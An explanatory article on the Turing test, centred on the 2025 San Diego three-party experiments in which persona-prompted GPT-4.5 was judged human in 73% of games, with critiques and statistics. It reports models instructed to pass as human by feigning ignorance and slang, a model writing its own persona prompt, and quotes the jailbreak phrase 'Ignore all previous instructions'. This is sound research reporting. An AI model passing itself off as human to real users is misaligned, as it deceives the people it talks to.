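# GPT-4.5 and the Three-Party Turing Test: The Experiment, Its Critics and the Forecasts It Was Held to Settle

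## Turing's test, his 1950 forecast and the trials before 2025

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in a typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. For more than seventy years, no machine was known to have passed it in a controlled experiment. That changed with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In March 2025, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at once, then picked which was the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) found that they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was playing a scripted character, in 73% of games, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

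By then, users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold had given probabilities for when a machine would pass the Turing test. Whether the 73% result settles their questions depends on which version of the test the questions were about. A machine's score can differ by tens of percentage points between versions.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game played only by people. An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which by asking them questions. The answers are typed so that voices don't give the players away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and might describe long strands if asked about his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is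 the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same.

Then a machine takes the man's place. On the usual modern reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* follows, the other player is a person of either sex. The interrogator now questions two witnesses, one human and one machine. The machine tries to pass as the human, while the human tries to help the interrogator identify the machine.

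Any subject is allowed. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness in his example pauses for about 30 seconds and then answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but a machine that wants to look human has good reason to be slow and a bit unreliable at arithmetic. (The language models of the 2020s would get similar advice from their experimenters, with spelling mistakes in place of bad sums.)

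Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine in the game as with a man pretending to be a woman. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who wrote an introduction to a later reprint of Turing's paper, thinks the man-and-woman game is there to provide the score the machine has to beat. Modern experimenters mostly use the simpler criterion of chance. An interrogator who can't tell the machine from the human will be right half the time, so the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, will be about 50%.

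Turing says almost nothing about who should judge. His forecast refers to an "average interrogator", but he doesn't say whether that person has ever used a chatbot or knows what such programs are bad at. He also doesn't say what the participants stand to gain. This matters because a human witness who is paid the same small fee whatever happens has little reason to try to prove they are human, and a bored witness is easy for a machine to beat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that Turing also doesn't say how many games to play before reaching a verdict.

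In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) concludes that there is no single Turing test and calls it underspecified as a formal test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with the machine and notices nothing odd, and aggressive probing, in which an AI expert tries to expose it. The same program could easily pass one and fail the other, and the 1950 rules allow both.

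### The forecast

Turing also made a prediction, which was much more specific than his rules. He believed that "in about fifty years' time", or by about 2000, people would be able to program computers to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of "making the right identification" after five minutes of questioning. The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹. Turing counted storage in binary digits, so this is roughly 125 megabytes, about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester machine he gave as an example.

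If the interrogator is right 70% of the time, the machine's win rate is 30%. This is a fairly modest target, because the interrogator can still tell humans from machines, though not reliably, and the machine is well short of the 50% that would make it indistinguishable from a human.

Even so, people later treated the 30% as a pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled 10 of 30 judges, and its promoters announced that it had passed. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025), the philosopher Marco Giunti discusses that case and distinguishes Turing's forecast from a criterion for passing. That seems right, because Turing was guessing what computers would manage by 2000, and nothing in the 1950 paper makes his guess a threshold for passing. Whether a machine has since met the forecast is a separate question with its own difficulties.

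### One witness or two

Turing's game is a three-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and says which is the human. Most trials before 2025 used a two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. The practical reason is that a two-party game against a machine needs only one person online, while a three-party game always needs two.

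The two-party version also has precedent in Turing's own writing. His 1950 paper mentions that examiners play the game without the second player, under the name of *viva voce*, to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. In the discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), he replaced the interrogator with a jury that judges many times and is sometimes dealing with a real man.

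People usually think the three-party test is harder for the machine than the two-party version. One of the two reasons Jones and Bergen give in their 2025 paper is that an interrogator can put the same question to both witnesses and compare their answers. A reply that seems plausible by itself may look strange next to a real person's.

The two designs also differ in the base rate, meaning how common machines are among the witnesses. In a three-party test the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. In a two-party test the interrogator has to guess how common machines are, and that guess affects the verdict. Suspicious interrogators will call everyone a machine, which lowers the scores of good programs, bad programs and humans, while trusting interrogators raise them. With two witnesses this bias mostly cancels out, because an interrogator who suspects both still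 has to pick one.

A score of 50% therefore means different things in the two formats. In a three-party test, the machine's share of the picks and the human's share add up to 100%, so 50% is the point where the interrogator can't tell them apart. In a two-party test, the two figures can move independently. If interrogators judge real humans to be human 67% of the time, a machine they can't distinguish from those humans would also score 67%, and they could to some extent distinguish one that scored 50%. Giunti makes a related distinction between an absolute criterion, with 50% as the ideal, and a relative one, which measures how close the machine comes to human performance.

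There is some experimental evidence that the format matters. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in both formats. When the model was instructed to act human, judges identified it correctly in 18 of 41 games (43.9%) with a single chat window and in 22 of 31 games (71.0%) with a human in a second window. Without those instructions, accuracy was 68.3% with one window and 93.1% with two.

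Those are big differences, but the second window wasn't the only change. The two-window games lasted five minutes instead of two, the players had to get through a quiz on the instructions, and both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge got it right. Any of these changes could have helped the judges. Every partner in the single-window games was a machine, so a judge could have scored 100% by always answering "machine". The experiment supports the view that judges catch more machines in a stricter set-up, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the second witness.

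The second witness can also help the machine, because the result of a three-party test depends partly on how human that witness seems. If the person is curt or distracted, the interrogator may judge the machine to be the human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, cite avoiding this problem as an advantage of leaving the second witness out.

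### The trials before 2025

For decades the main public trial was the Loebner Prize, a contest in which chatbots tried to fool a panel of judges. It ran from the early 1990s until around 2020, awarding small prizes each year but never the grand prize.

Tests of language models drew many more participants. In 2023 an online game called *Human or Not?* gave more than a million people two minutes to work out whether they were talking to a person or a bot. Players who had been talking to a bot spotted it 60% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because both sides had to question each other while trying to show that they were human. The organisers also included no weak chatbot for comparison, so there was no way to tell whether players missed bots because the bots were convincing or because the players were careless.

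Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, tried to fix some of these problems with a two-party test on a public website. Games lasted up to five minutes, and one player was clearly the interrogator. One of the machines was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules and has almost no understanding. The others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each given a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions on which character to play and how to type.

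GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt. In the first round of results, it ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 41% with the best. After a light edit to the best prompt, telling the model to be a little less informal, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of 855 games. They judged actual humans to be human 66% of the time.

So GPT-4 had roughly reached the 50% expected from chance but scored far below people. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous, and the conditions give further reasons for caution. They recruited unpaid players through social media, and some human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun, which probably lowered the human score. The study also had the base-rate problem, since humans were the witnesses in only 260 of the 1,405 games in the first analysis. Players leaned towards answering "AI", perhaps because they had guessed that few other people were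 online.

ELIZA did surprisingly well in that first round, scoring 27%, higher than every version of GPT-3.5. Some interrogators said they judged it human because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI.

The 2024 study was a controlled experiment. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and paid 500 people recruited through the research platform Prolific to play one game each. They randomly assigned each interrogator to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. The persona prompt, adapted from the previous year's best one, told the models to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. After five minutes interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real humans 67%.

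Judges caught ELIZA in nearly four games out of five, which suggests that GPT-4's 54% score was not the result of guessing. If everybody had been guessing, ELIZA would also have passed as human about half the time. Jones and Bergen had decided beforehand that the test required ELIZA to score below chance and GPT-4 not to, and by that rule GPT-4 passed.

GPT-4 failed by the stricter rule. Interrogators called real people human 13 percentage points more often than they did GPT-4, a statistically significant gap, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. With an even mix of humans and GPT-4, they would have been right about 56% of the time, slightly better than chance.

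The interrogators mostly didn't probe very hard. Small talk was their most common approach, used in 36% of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts were more about spelling, tone and personality than knowledge or reasoning. Those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, although this is only a correlation. Interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the others.

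In a later version of the study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added a second run with undergraduates, using the same prompt on a newer model, GPT-4o. The students judged it human 77% of the time, against 71% for actual humans. Both the model and the interrogators had changed, so the rise from 54% can't be attributed entirely to better AI. But a machine had now matched people in the two-party format, and the obvious next step was to test the two side by side, as Turing had described.

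### How forecasting sites settle a question

Metaculus is a website where users estimate the probability or date of future events. It combines their estimates into a community forecast and scores users on their accuracy. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in an outcome with play money, and the share price serves as a probability. Questions on both sites have resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question is settled. When the event happens or the deadline passes, someone resolves the question by comparing those conditions with what took place and declaring the answer. On Metaculus the site's administrators do this, and on Manifold it is usually whoever wrote the question. Two questions with "Turing test" in the title can resolve in opposite ways on the same evidence if their criteria differ, for example if one requires five minutes of chat and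 the other several hours with experts.

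## The case that GPT-4.5 passed: the San Diego experiments

The two-party tests had shown that a language model with a good persona prompt could pass for a person when the interrogator had nobody to compare it with. In their March 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen had interrogators compare the model with a real person. The work appeared in PNAS in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The journal version has a more careful title and adds an experiment in which the games lasted 15 minutes instead of five.

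### One game

To start each game, the software paired two participants who were online and randomly made one the interrogator and the other the human witness. It then added an AI as the second witness. The interrogator had a split screen with a chat window for each witness, and knew that one was a person and the other an AI.

The interrogator wrote first in both windows. After that the two sides of each chat took turns, with at most 300 characters per message. The witnesses couldn't see each other's conversations, and both aimed to persuade the interrogator that they were the human.

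The chat closed after five minutes, though the interrogator could stop sooner. The interrogator then picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence on a slider from a total guess to 100%, and typed a reason. Some reasons were specific, such as "they had a typo", while others were little more than a gut feeling. Players didn't find out after a game whether the verdict was right.

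The median conversation was eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so a typical interrogator saw only about four replies from each witness before deciding.

Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness. Jones and Bergen started with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who earned course credit and were 21 years old on average. They then repeated the experiment with 158 paid workers from Prolific, whose average age was 39. After exclusions they had 1,023 games to analyse, 576 from Prolific and 447 from the undergraduates. (The paper's text gives 445 for the undergraduates, but the wins and losses in its table add up to 447.)

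As in their 2024 study, they registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick a definition of a pass to suit the scores.

### The machines and their prompts

Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model that anyone can download. They had first tried seven language models and five prompts in an exploratory study, and these two models and the persona prompt did best. For comparison, they added ELIZA and OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

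GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also supplied things a human participant would know, such as the rules of the game, recent news, and the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses at UC San Diego. It was minimal only in that it gave no advice on how to seem human.

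The persona prompt gave the model the same background and told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture, uses slang, writes very little and doesn't know much about most subjects. A language model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry one after the other, which few 19-year-olds can do, so to pass it has to hide most of its knowledge. The character's limited knowledge deals with this problem, which Turing's imagined machine had only with arithmetic.

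Language models also write much faster than people, so the software briefly delayed each AI message to imitate the time a person would spend reading and typing. The delay depended on the lengths of the incoming message and the model's reply.

GPT-4o played only with the minimal prompt, so its score shows how a capable model did without a persona. It probably could have scored higher with one, having scored 77% that way in the earlier two-party test.

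Over four games, each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA. The persona versions therefore have about twice as many games as the others in the table below. Nobody judged the persona version of GPT-4.5 twice, so a handful of gullible interrogators can't explain its score.

### The win rates

The table gives each machine's wins in the two groups.

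| Machine | Prolific | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
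| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

GPT-4.5 beat a real person in nearly three out of four games with the persona prompt and in just over a third with the minimal prompt. The model and the pool of interrogators were the same in both cases, so describing a character was enough to double its win rate. The persona raised LLaMa's win rate less, from 38% to 56%.

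Without the persona, GPT-4.5 didn't do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a program sixty years older. Even so, both models given the minimal prompt exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast.

Every machine did worse against the undergraduates than against the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with the human witnesses, such as the latest slang and where to get lunch on campus. But the students still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

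### Two standards for a pass

Even a machine that interrogators can't tell from a human will rarely win exactly half its games, just as a fair coin rarely gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses. A win rate of 45% might mean that interrogators could sometimes spot the machine, or it might be bad luck. A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a score at least that low. Researchers usually treat a score as too unlikely to be luck if its p-value is under 0.05.

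Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona easily met this standard in both groups. LLaMa with the persona also met it in both, though only just among the undergraduates, where its win rate was 45.4% (p = 0.08).

A machine can meet this standard simply by playing too few games. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won only 32 of 76 games (42%) on Prolific, but the p-value was 0.09, so its score wasn't significantly below 50%. If it had won at the same rate over twice as many games, the p-value would have been about 0.03 and it would have failed. LLaMa with the minimal prompt also wasn't significantly below 50% on Prolific. Both minimal-prompt versions clearly failed with the undergraduates.

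Careless interrogators would be another problem. If everybody picked at random, every machine would score about 50% and pass. This is why ELIZA was in the experiment. Its win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, with p-values under 0.001, so the interrogators were paying enough attention to catch a weak machine most of the time. (They may still have been too careless to catch a good one, but they weren't just tossing coins.)

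The more demanding standard is a win rate significantly above 50%, meaning interrogators picked the machine more often than the real person. Neither random guessing nor a small number of games makes this easier to reach. GPT-4.5 with the persona reached it in both groups, again with p-values under 0.001. Its win rate was lower among the undergraduates, where the margin of error puts the true rate between roughly 60% and 78%. LLaMa with the persona reached the standard on Prolific but not among the undergraduates.

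The evidence that GPT-4.5 passed is much stronger than the evidence that LLaMa did. LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates depends on a failure to find a difference in 108 games, whereas GPT-4.5's result would be very hard to get by chance. Jones and Bergen say they know of nobody who has proposed that a machine must beat humans to pass.

### The 15-minute games

The extra experiment in the PNAS version tests whether the machines passed only because five minutes is short. Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. This time nobody could stop early, so every game ran the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, which gave the interrogator about 11 replies from each witness instead of four.

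OpenAI had by then retired GPT-4.5, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5 and kept the persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59.3%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (55.6%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (16.8%).

Neither language model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both passed, and ELIZA failed again. Jones and Bergen call GPT-5's advantage over humans marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.023 before correcting for multiple tests and 0.05 after. LLaMa's win rate wasn't significantly above 50%.

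A longer conversation didn't stop the machines from passing, but it may have helped the interrogators a bit. GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 got from Prolific workers in five minutes, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa offers a better comparison because it played both lengths on Prolific with the persona prompt. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant by itself, but both are in the direction we'd expect if extra time helps people spot machines. GPT-4.5's win rate might have fallen too, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

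### Tests of newer models

There appears to be no published three-party test of the standard kind with a model released in 2026. The closest is a Finnish experiment with ChatGPT 5.2, released in December 2025. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail, partly because it had much less Finnish than English to learn from and because everyday Finnish differs so much from formal written Finnish. They ran 36 games in May 2026. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 and wrong in 16, and in the other three the judges were too unsure for their choice to count.

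The judges sent each question to both witnesses and saw the two answers at the same moment, so they couldn't use typing speed to tell the witnesses apart. They had no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. During that time the judges were also answering someone else's questions, and on average they asked only about five of their own, so the test may not have been much tougher than the San Diego one.

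The Finnish model also wrote its own persona prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model believable. It described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, sometimes hesitates and isn't entirely consistent. They added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which they accept may have helped the machine.

With only 36 games, this is weak evidence that people can't tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a human. The judges could have been right in 23 games, or 64%, and the model would still have passed. The experiment also had no weak chatbot to show whether the judges were paying attention, although their mistakes don't look like random guessing. When they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, they were wrong 15 times and right twice.

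Passing for one particular person is a different task. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Who are you?* with an AI system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system at the same time and had to say which was which. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, which isn't significantly different from chance, but 20 rounds are too few to say much either way.

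*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) also tested whether AI models could judge the San Diego conversations, by showing them pairs of finished chats and asking which one was with the human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time. The original interrogators, who could choose their own questions, were right in 53% of the 1,023 games. The two figures may not cover exactly the same games, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the machines' messages contained clues that people often missed.

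### Why Jones and Bergen call it a pass

Jones and Bergen take Turing's game to be a test of whether interrogators can reliably tell the machine from the human. In their experiments, people couldn't do this when GPT-4.5 or LLaMa had the persona prompt. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a cleverer judge or another machine could have found a difference, because Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator.

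They call their version "standard" because Turing left so much of the procedure open that they had to choose a set-up. They used the one they say is most widely regarded as the original, in which an ordinary person talks to a human and a machine for five minutes and then decides which is the human. They accept that tests with experts, cash incentives or several hours of conversation might turn out differently, but they treat those as variations on the test, not as conditions for passing it.

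They also argue that the result is robust, because GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in two quite different groups of people and the persona-prompted models passed again when conversations lasted 15 minutes instead of five. Most of the evidence for this comes from the two five-minute runs, since the 15-minute run used a different OpenAI model, whose lead over humans was marginal.

Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that GPT-4.5 passed because of its persona prompt, and that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. They argue that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA also did only what people had written for it. Without a prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the persona by default, and it would be odd to count the same behaviour as a pass then but not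 when it came from a prompt.

They do think the models' dependence on the prompt shows a real limitation. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the PNAS paper, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish experiment suggests that this limitation may already be shrinking, since ChatGPT 5.2 came up with a workable character when asked for one.

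A perfect imitation of a person should win half the time, so a machine that wins 73% of the time is behaving differently from the people it competes with. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. If both witnesses were real people, interrogators might well prefer the one with the livelier personality, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human. Interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5's teenage persona fitted their idea of a person better than most of the real people did. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done just as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

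## The case that the test was too easy, and the replies

Without disputing the scores, critics of the San Diego result argue that the conditions made it too easy for a machine to win, or that winning means less than it seems to.

### Weak questioning

The difficulty of a Turing test depends on the questions interrogators ask, and the San Diego interrogators mostly asked easy ones. Jones and Bergen sorted the games by what the interrogators did, and a game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, for example by asking what the witness did for a living. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, asked whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

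Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "Ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its instructions. Few people did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe such things. These are only correlations, and people who think of trying a jailbreak may be better judges anyway.

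The interrogators also had little reason to try hard, since they got the same pay or course credit whether they were right or wrong. Rahimov and colleagues criticise the study for this and for not checking that participants had understood the instructions. They add that interrogators got worse at spotting the machine as they played more games, although practice should have helped. But the decline was significant only among the Prolific workers, and nobody in either group had feedback to learn from.

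The best reply is that better-informed interrogators didn't do better. People who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, had no consistent advantage in the five-minute games and none in the 15-minute ones. But this reply is weaker than it sounds, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day to write emails may never have looked for the questions it gets wrong, and the study had no group of people who had looked for them.

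There were certainly differences that better judges could have found. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why people might fail to tell a machine's text from a human's: either the texts don't differ, so no judge could do better than chance, or they differ and the judges miss it. We can't determine from a Turing test score which reason applies.

To separate the two, the researchers collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and the like. Judges then saw one human answer and one AI answer and had to say which was which. A simple statistical model, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, could tell GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time. The human judges did much worse, though better than chance, and GPT-5 itself was far more accurate than they were.

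Jones and Bergen asked their interrogators to pick the human, which may explain why experience with chatbots didn't help in San Diego. When people judged single written answers against GPT-5, frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking the AI's answer but no better at picking the human's. People in general were also better at picking the AI's answer. A live chat might work differently, though.

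The San Diego conversations also contained clues to which participant was human. *Inverse Turing Bench* includes 557 of the longer games, in which the original interrogators were right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, picked the human in 89% of those games.

Interrogators may also have made poor use of their freedom to choose questions. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 students read transcripts of two-party games and give their own verdicts. These readers were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the students who had asked the questions, and the difference wasn't significant.

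The critics are right that the interrogators missed a lot. But Turing's forecast was about ordinary people, and the result shows that such people, asking ordinary questions, couldn't pick out the human, though it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 writes just like a person.

### Too little time

Five minutes of chat gives interrogators little evidence, but GPT-5 and LLaMa also passed in the 15-minute games. In the five-minute study, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were more accurate in longer games against LLaMa, but not significantly so across all the machines. In the 15-minute study, they found that the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

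Longer conversations didn't consistently make the model easier to identify in other three-party tests either. Rahimov and colleagues describe an experiment by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría in which conversations lasted about seven minutes and interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten. The Finnish judges had no time limit and ChatGPT 5.2 still passed, although the judges asked few questions.

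In the stricter test by Rahimov and colleagues, judges correctly identified the machine in 71% of games. They also had five minutes, but the median conversation had 14 messages instead of eight. But the machine was about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa model tested in San Diego, and a much stronger one would probably have fooled the judges more often.

Their judges were also ordinary crowd workers. Rahimov and colleagues recommend using judges with experience of detecting language models, but they didn't test any. People who know a subject first-hand may also notice gaps that don't show up in small talk, though there is only a little evidence for this. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

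The five-minute limit probably doesn't explain why the machines went undetected, because tripling the time didn't expose them. Several hours of questioning by people who know what to look for might expose them, but there appears to be no published test of that kind with a strong model and a good persona prompt.

### Departures from Turing's rules

Two months before the GPT-4.5 result, Temtsin (2025) argued in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that none of the studies in which a language model had passed followed Turing's instructions precisely. The San Diego experiment is open to the same complaint because it left out the man-and-woman game and had a time limit. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the time limit is part of Turing's forecast, not his criterion.

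Temtsin ran both games, with ordinary people as interrogators and no time limit. The machine was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Interrogators were right 43% of the time in the man-and-woman game, so by Turing's comparison the machine needed to fool about 57% of them. It fooled one interrogator in 37 games, or about 3%.

That is far below GPT-4.5's 73%, and the model, the prompt and the procedure all differed. Temtsin suggests that short time limits may explain why machines had passed in other studies, since participants in both of these games needed more than five minutes. But in Temtsin's own data, game length had no significant effect on the verdicts.

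The prompt probably explains more of the difference. Temtsin's prompt asked for formal language, while the San Diego persona used slang and wrote very little. In San Diego, changing only the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The model matters too, but GPT-4 with a slangy persona had already persuaded 54% of interrogators that it was human in the two-party test of 2024.

Procedure still seems to explain part of the difference in results. In San Diego even ELIZA won 23% of its games, and a 1960s chatbot seems unlikely to be more convincing than GPT-4 Turbo with a stuffy prompt. Temtsin's interrogators were probably more careful, or had more chance to be. Running the San Diego persona under Temtsin's rules would help show how much the procedure mattered. The Finnish test came fairly close, with an untimed three-party game and a casual persona, and its model passed.

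Following Turing more closely could also make the test easier for the machine. In some passages he seems to have both the man and the machine pretend to be a woman. Jones and Bergen note that this would probably make the interrogator's task harder, since both witnesses would be pretending.

### The persona did the work

GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona, so some of the credit seems to belong to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions. That is a good reply if the question is whether a machine passed, because the interrogators were talking to a machine no matter who wrote its instructions.

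A stronger version of the objection is that the persona won by superficial tricks such as slang and missing capitals. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. This reply is less convincing, because the most common kind of reason interrogators gave for their verdicts was the witness's writing style, which came up in 27% of games. If an interrogator decides by style, the witness who writes more casually can win whatever else it says.

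The Finnish test shows how this can happen. In one of Segersven and Henttonen's examples, a judge asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, while those who asked about memories, tastes and feelings did somewhat better than chance.

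The persona also fooled AI judges reading the San Diego conversations. According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and only 59% when it had one. The figures for the original interrogators were 69% and 40%. GPTZero, which works from statistical patterns in the wording, did about equally well either way. The persona seems to have hidden the signs a reader would notice but not the statistical ones.

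Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out for themselves how to seem human still has some merit. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote in Finland was good, and it warned against habits that give chatbots away, such as lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. But the researchers had asked for it beforehand. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt had to invent a character during the game, and nobody seems to have tested whether newer models can do that.

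### What the statistics can show

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and this matters most for LLaMa's pass among the undergraduates. With only 108 games, the confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students' true accuracy could have been anywhere from 45% to 64%. At 64%, they would have spotted the machine fairly often.

(The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for this result. The usual one-sided calculation from 49 wins in 108 games gives about 0.17, so the pass was less narrow than it looks, but the margin of error is just as wide.)

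A better method would be an equivalence test. The researchers would decide in advance what difference from 50% is too small to matter, for example ten percentage points either way, and then run enough games to show that the true win rate lies within that range. LLaMa's score among the undergraduates wouldn't meet this standard. Its other scores are more reassuring because the doubt is whether they are too high for the range. Its win rate in the 15-minute games, for example, makes it unlikely that interrogators could pick the human much more than half the time.

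Interrogators facing the persona version of GPT-4.5 were right only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every answer would have made them right 73% of the time, so they must have picked up on a real difference between the witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4's own answers were longer than people's, but when asked to pick the human answer it tended to choose the longer one, so it did much worse than chance.

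Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never score above 50% in a Turing test, and that a higher score is a sign of a flawed experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people would also beat others at seeming human. That explains how GPT-4.5 could score 73% in a properly run test, but it doesn't make the model indistinguishable from the people it played against. "Indistinguishable" better describes a model that scores near 50%, as LLaMa did.

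Whether 73% counts as a pass therefore depends on the criterion. GPT-4.5 clearly passed if the machine has to stop interrogators from reliably picking the human, but not if it has to behave so much like a person that there is no difference to notice.

### Humanlikeness and intelligence

It's natural to take a pass as evidence that machines can think. A 2026 commentary in *Nature* cites the GPT-4.5 result as part of the evidence that AI already has general intelligence. (One of its authors is Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the experiment.)

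The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had argued in *Science* in 2024, before the experiment, that people's verdicts are a poor guide to what a machine can do because people readily see a mind behind simple programs that produce fluent language. This tendency is known as the ELIZA effect.

The San Diego data support that worry only in part. ELIZA won about as many of its games as GPT-4o did, and it can't have done so by seeming cleverer. But Jones and Bergen found that many of the people who chose ELIZA did so because, as in the 2023 test, it didn't behave like a modern AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These interrogators were comparing ELIZA with ChatGPT, not imagining a great mind inside it.

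Another problem with treating the game as an intelligence test is that knowing a lot can count against a witness. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

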